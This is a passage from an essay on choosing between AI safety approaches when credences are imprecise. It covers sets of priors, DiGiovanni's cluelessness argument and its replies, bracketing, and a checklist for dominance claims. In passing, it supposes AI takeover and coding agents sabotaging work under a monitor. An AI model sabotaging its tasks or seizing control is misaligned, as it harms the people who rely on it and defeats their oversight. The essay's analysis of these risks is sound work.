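However, a committee can make the same mistake as the cautious bettor. Suppose one grant gains 15 if AI progress is gradual and loses 10 if it is sudden, and another does the reverse. A committee that funds only grants that beat doing nothing under every member's prior might reject each one at separate meetings, although together they would have gained 5 in either case. The committee can avoid this by comparing whole plans, including decisions it expects to make later, because funding both grants dominates funding neither.

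### Whether a single credence would be better

The main argument for sets of priors is that the evidence often doesn't support any particular number. Elga, who argues against the idea, gives the example of a stranger who takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is hard to say whether the chance that the next object is toothpaste is 18%, 54% or 91%, and more careful thought wouldn't help. The philosopher Mark Kaplan calls insisting on a number in such cases "false precision". Someone forced to name a credence may say 80% without any reason to prefer it to 75%.

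Many claims about future AI are guesses about systems that nobody has built. A reader who sees only "80%" can't tell whether it is such a guess or is based on a thousand similar cases.

The main practical objection to sets of priors is that they leave too many options unranked. Jon Williamson argues that this paralyses decision making. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the ability to represent incomparable options is one of the reasons for using sets. Both points apply to Dung and Mai's table, where as many as 15 of the 21 pairs are incomparable. Replacing the set with a single prior would rank those pairs, but it wouldn't provide any more evidence about them.

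A more specific complaint is that a clear ranking can be lost entirely because one prior favors a different option. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, describe an essay in which Magnus Vinding proposes replacing the yes-or-no test with degrees of preference. One of Vinding's formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of the two options' ranges of expected values by the sum of the ranges' half-widths. By this formula, Fast beats General to a degree of 0.25.

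The formula doesn't work well when the same unknown affects both options. For M and N, from an earlier example, it gives M a degree of only 0.625, although M is ahead under every prior. The decision theorist Jesse Clifton suggests using the midpoint of the differences instead, which would put M ahead by 0.1 and Fast ahead of General by 0.05. Clifton notes that this rule can produce cycles, in which one option beats a second, the second beats a third and the third beats the first. A degree of preference may add useful information, but it can't replace a list of the priors that favour each option.

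### The argument from unawareness

The strongest sceptical argument is that people can't rank any two actions by their total consequences, because there are too many consequences no one has thought of. Anthony DiGiovanni developed this argument in a 2025 series of posts, and *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) condenses the series into three premises about impartial altruism, the aim of doing the most good for everyone, wherever and whenever they live.

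1. To be justified in preferring one action to another on these grounds, we must in some sense expect that an ideal version of ourselves, able to weigh up every consequence, would give it the higher expected value.
2. If our understanding of the consequences is too coarse, we have no basis for expecting this, and the two actions are incomparable.
3. Our understanding of the total consequences of any two actions is that coarse, partly because there are possibilities we haven't thought of.

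It follows that nobody is justified in preferring any action to any other on impartial grounds. The set of reasonable priors is so wide that, for any two actions, each does better than the other under some prior in the set. This applies to every pair of alignment approaches, and to the choice between using an approach and doing nothing. In DiGiovanni's model of an AI safety intervention, the overall effect is good under some reasonable estimates and bad under others.

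The third premise relies partly on past surprises. In *AMA*, a 2026 question-and-answer session, DiGiovanni says that most people who warned early on about advanced AI thought their work was robustly good. Such warnings might also have drawn attention to the technology and sped up its development. A participant replies that people had discussed this danger by 2011, so anyone who overlooked it had misjudged a known risk. DiGiovanni thinks people knew of the risk only vaguely and gave it too little weight because they didn't see how it would come about. The number of past surprises therefore depends partly on how vague an idea can be and still count as awareness.

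It is also unclear which priors belong in the set. DiGiovanni advises trying to choose credences as someone with a single prior would, but including all the candidate priors when choosing one over the others seems arbitrary. People differ about what seems arbitrary, so two careful people could follow this advice and get very different sets. Such a set is also harder for a critic to check than one made from named experts' estimates.

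### The case for acting on a best guess, and other replies

In August 2026 the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, ran a competition for critiques of the argument. The forum received 76 entries and published many of them during its *Cluelessness Critiques Week*. The three judges, including DiGiovanni, said their minds had "not been significantly changed".

One argument for acting on a best guess is that a judgment only slightly better than chance is still better than none. DiGiovanni replies that nobody has direct evidence that intuitions about total consequences are even slightly better than chance. It is also unclear how to weigh the weak evidence from near-term forecasting against other considerations, such as biases in which possibilities occur to us.

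Another argument is that possibilities nobody has thought of are as likely to be good as bad, so they cancel out. DiGiovanni replies that not knowing whether they are good or bad overall is different from knowing that they cancel out. For instance, finding a new danger should change what a person expects from the dangers still undiscovered, and there is no reason to think the unknown possibilities would still cancel out exactly after that change.

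The AI researcher Richard Ngo objects that everyday decisions also involve incomplete models and unforeseen possibilities, yet people sensibly trust their best guesses about them. DiGiovanni answers that a comparison fails only when it depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the missing details, and that comparisons of total impartial value depend on such choices while everyday ones usually don't. Buhler (2026) points out in *The Train to Arbitraryland* that the line between the two kinds of comparison is unclear. This makes the most general version of the conclusion harder to defend, though it doesn't show that comparisons of total value avoid the problem.

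West (2026) suggests in *Unawareness as a computational constraint* that people often already have the relevant facts but haven't worked out what they imply. If so, more thinking, perhaps with help from AI, could make comparisons possible. DiGiovanni agrees that better theory or sufficiently advanced AI might do this, but thinks the required theory would be extraordinarily complex.

A more pragmatic reply is to ignore the argument. Crisford (2026), in *A case for ignoring unawareness*, explains that this is appealing because, if the argument is right, we have no good reason to choose anything, so we may as well assume it is wrong. But DiGiovanni points out that people have other reasons for acting, such as honesty and compassion, which would still apply if it were right.

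A more direct response is to accept Elga's argument that credences should be precise. Grilo (2026) does so, and therefore isn't concerned about an argument that relies on imprecise ones. This response is only as strong as Elga's argument, and it doesn't show that anyone's precise credences about the far future are reliable.

In the competition's winning essay, Elliott Thornley accepts sets of priors but disputes the conclusion. By the mixture theorem, an action that is best under no prior does worse than some mixture of actions under every prior, so some preferences are justified even when the set is very wide. Thornley recommends choosing an action that is uniquely best under some prior. Someone could find one by stating their best-guess credences and maximizing expected value.

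Aldred and Tremlett report that Clifton found the argument neat but doubted that being best under one prior matters much. Continuing to work for a relatively responsible AI company might be best under one prior and terrible under another that favours leaving to campaign for a pause. Thornley's argument shows that the original conclusion is too strong, but it would still allow both choices.

These replies give people reasons to act on a best guess about total consequences when they have nothing better, but none of them shows that the guess is accurate. DiGiovanni notes that two people could behave the same way, one because they believe they have weighed the consequences and the other only because nobody has suggested anything better. The second person may be more willing to change course, so it helps to say which reason is behind a choice.

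### What survives for narrower comparisons

Comparing two approaches by how likely they are to prevent a particular failure is much easier than comparing them by total impartial value. Suppose that using X instead of Y would lower the chance of an AI takeover by two percentage points, and raise the chances of a good future under human control and of a war that ends civilization by one point each. X is better at preventing takeovers regardless of how we value the three outcomes. But if the good future is worth 100 and the war is worth 0, X is better overall only if a takeover is worth less than 50. Most people would put a takeover far below that, but someone who thought the AI systems might have very good lives could disagree.

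The argument from unawareness mainly threatens the second comparison. DiGiovanni accepts that people can trust comparisons when they understand the mechanisms involved and have a record of success in similar situations. A developer may have both when asking which of two monitors will catch more sabotage by next month's coding agents. Which approach will restrain a superintelligence is also a narrow question, but it is very hard to answer because we have neither the understanding nor the record.

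Subset arguments hold up better than most, because an overlooked possibility can reverse the ranking only if it makes X fail but not Y.

A regulator responsible for preventing accidents, for example, has good reason to decide on the narrower question alone, without estimating the total value of the future, but an impartial altruist needs a reason to set the other consequences aside. A family of proposals called bracketing is meant to provide one by basing decisions only on the consequences that people aren't clueless about. A defence of one version shared second place in the competition. DiGiovanni calls that defence rigorous but doubts that the best-justified versions of bracketing would give much practical guidance.

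### A checklist for dominance claims

A claim that one approach is ahead under every reasonable prior should come with enough detail for a critic to repeat the comparison. Readers should look for answers to these questions:

1. What does each approach assume, and what happens if it works, partly works or fails?
2. Which priors are in the set, where did they come from, and which did people exclude?
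3. Which of the seven conditions behind a subset comparison did people check, and which did they take for granted?
4. Which pairs are unranked, and which rule, if any, did people use to choose between them?
5. At what credence does each close ranking flip?
6. What new evidence, prior or option would change the result?

The earlier comparison of two plans, prevention and recovery, can serve as an example. Prevention was ahead for all ten reviewers of Carlsmith's report who gave the necessary estimates. A short report on that result might look like this:

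| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumptions | Prevention works if the third premise is false. Recovery works if the third and fourth are true and the fifth is false. |
| Set of priors | The ten reviewers' estimates and all their averages, mostly from 2022 or earlier |
| Conditions | Costs unchecked. Recovery starts with a disaster, which favours prevention. The plans are not alternatives. |
| Unranked pairs | None for these ten. Two other reviewers gave too few figures to include. |
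| Closest flip | For Levinstein, recovery leads if the credence in the third premise rises from 65% to more than 71%. |
| What would change the result | Giving each premise its own interval, or adding a reviewer who thinks recovery likelier to work |

In this case, the entry on conditions matters more than the ranking. Recovery works only in states where prevention fails, so a funder who dropped recovery would lose all of its protection. On Levinstein's estimates, prevention alone has a 35% chance of working, and the two plans together have a 61% chance.
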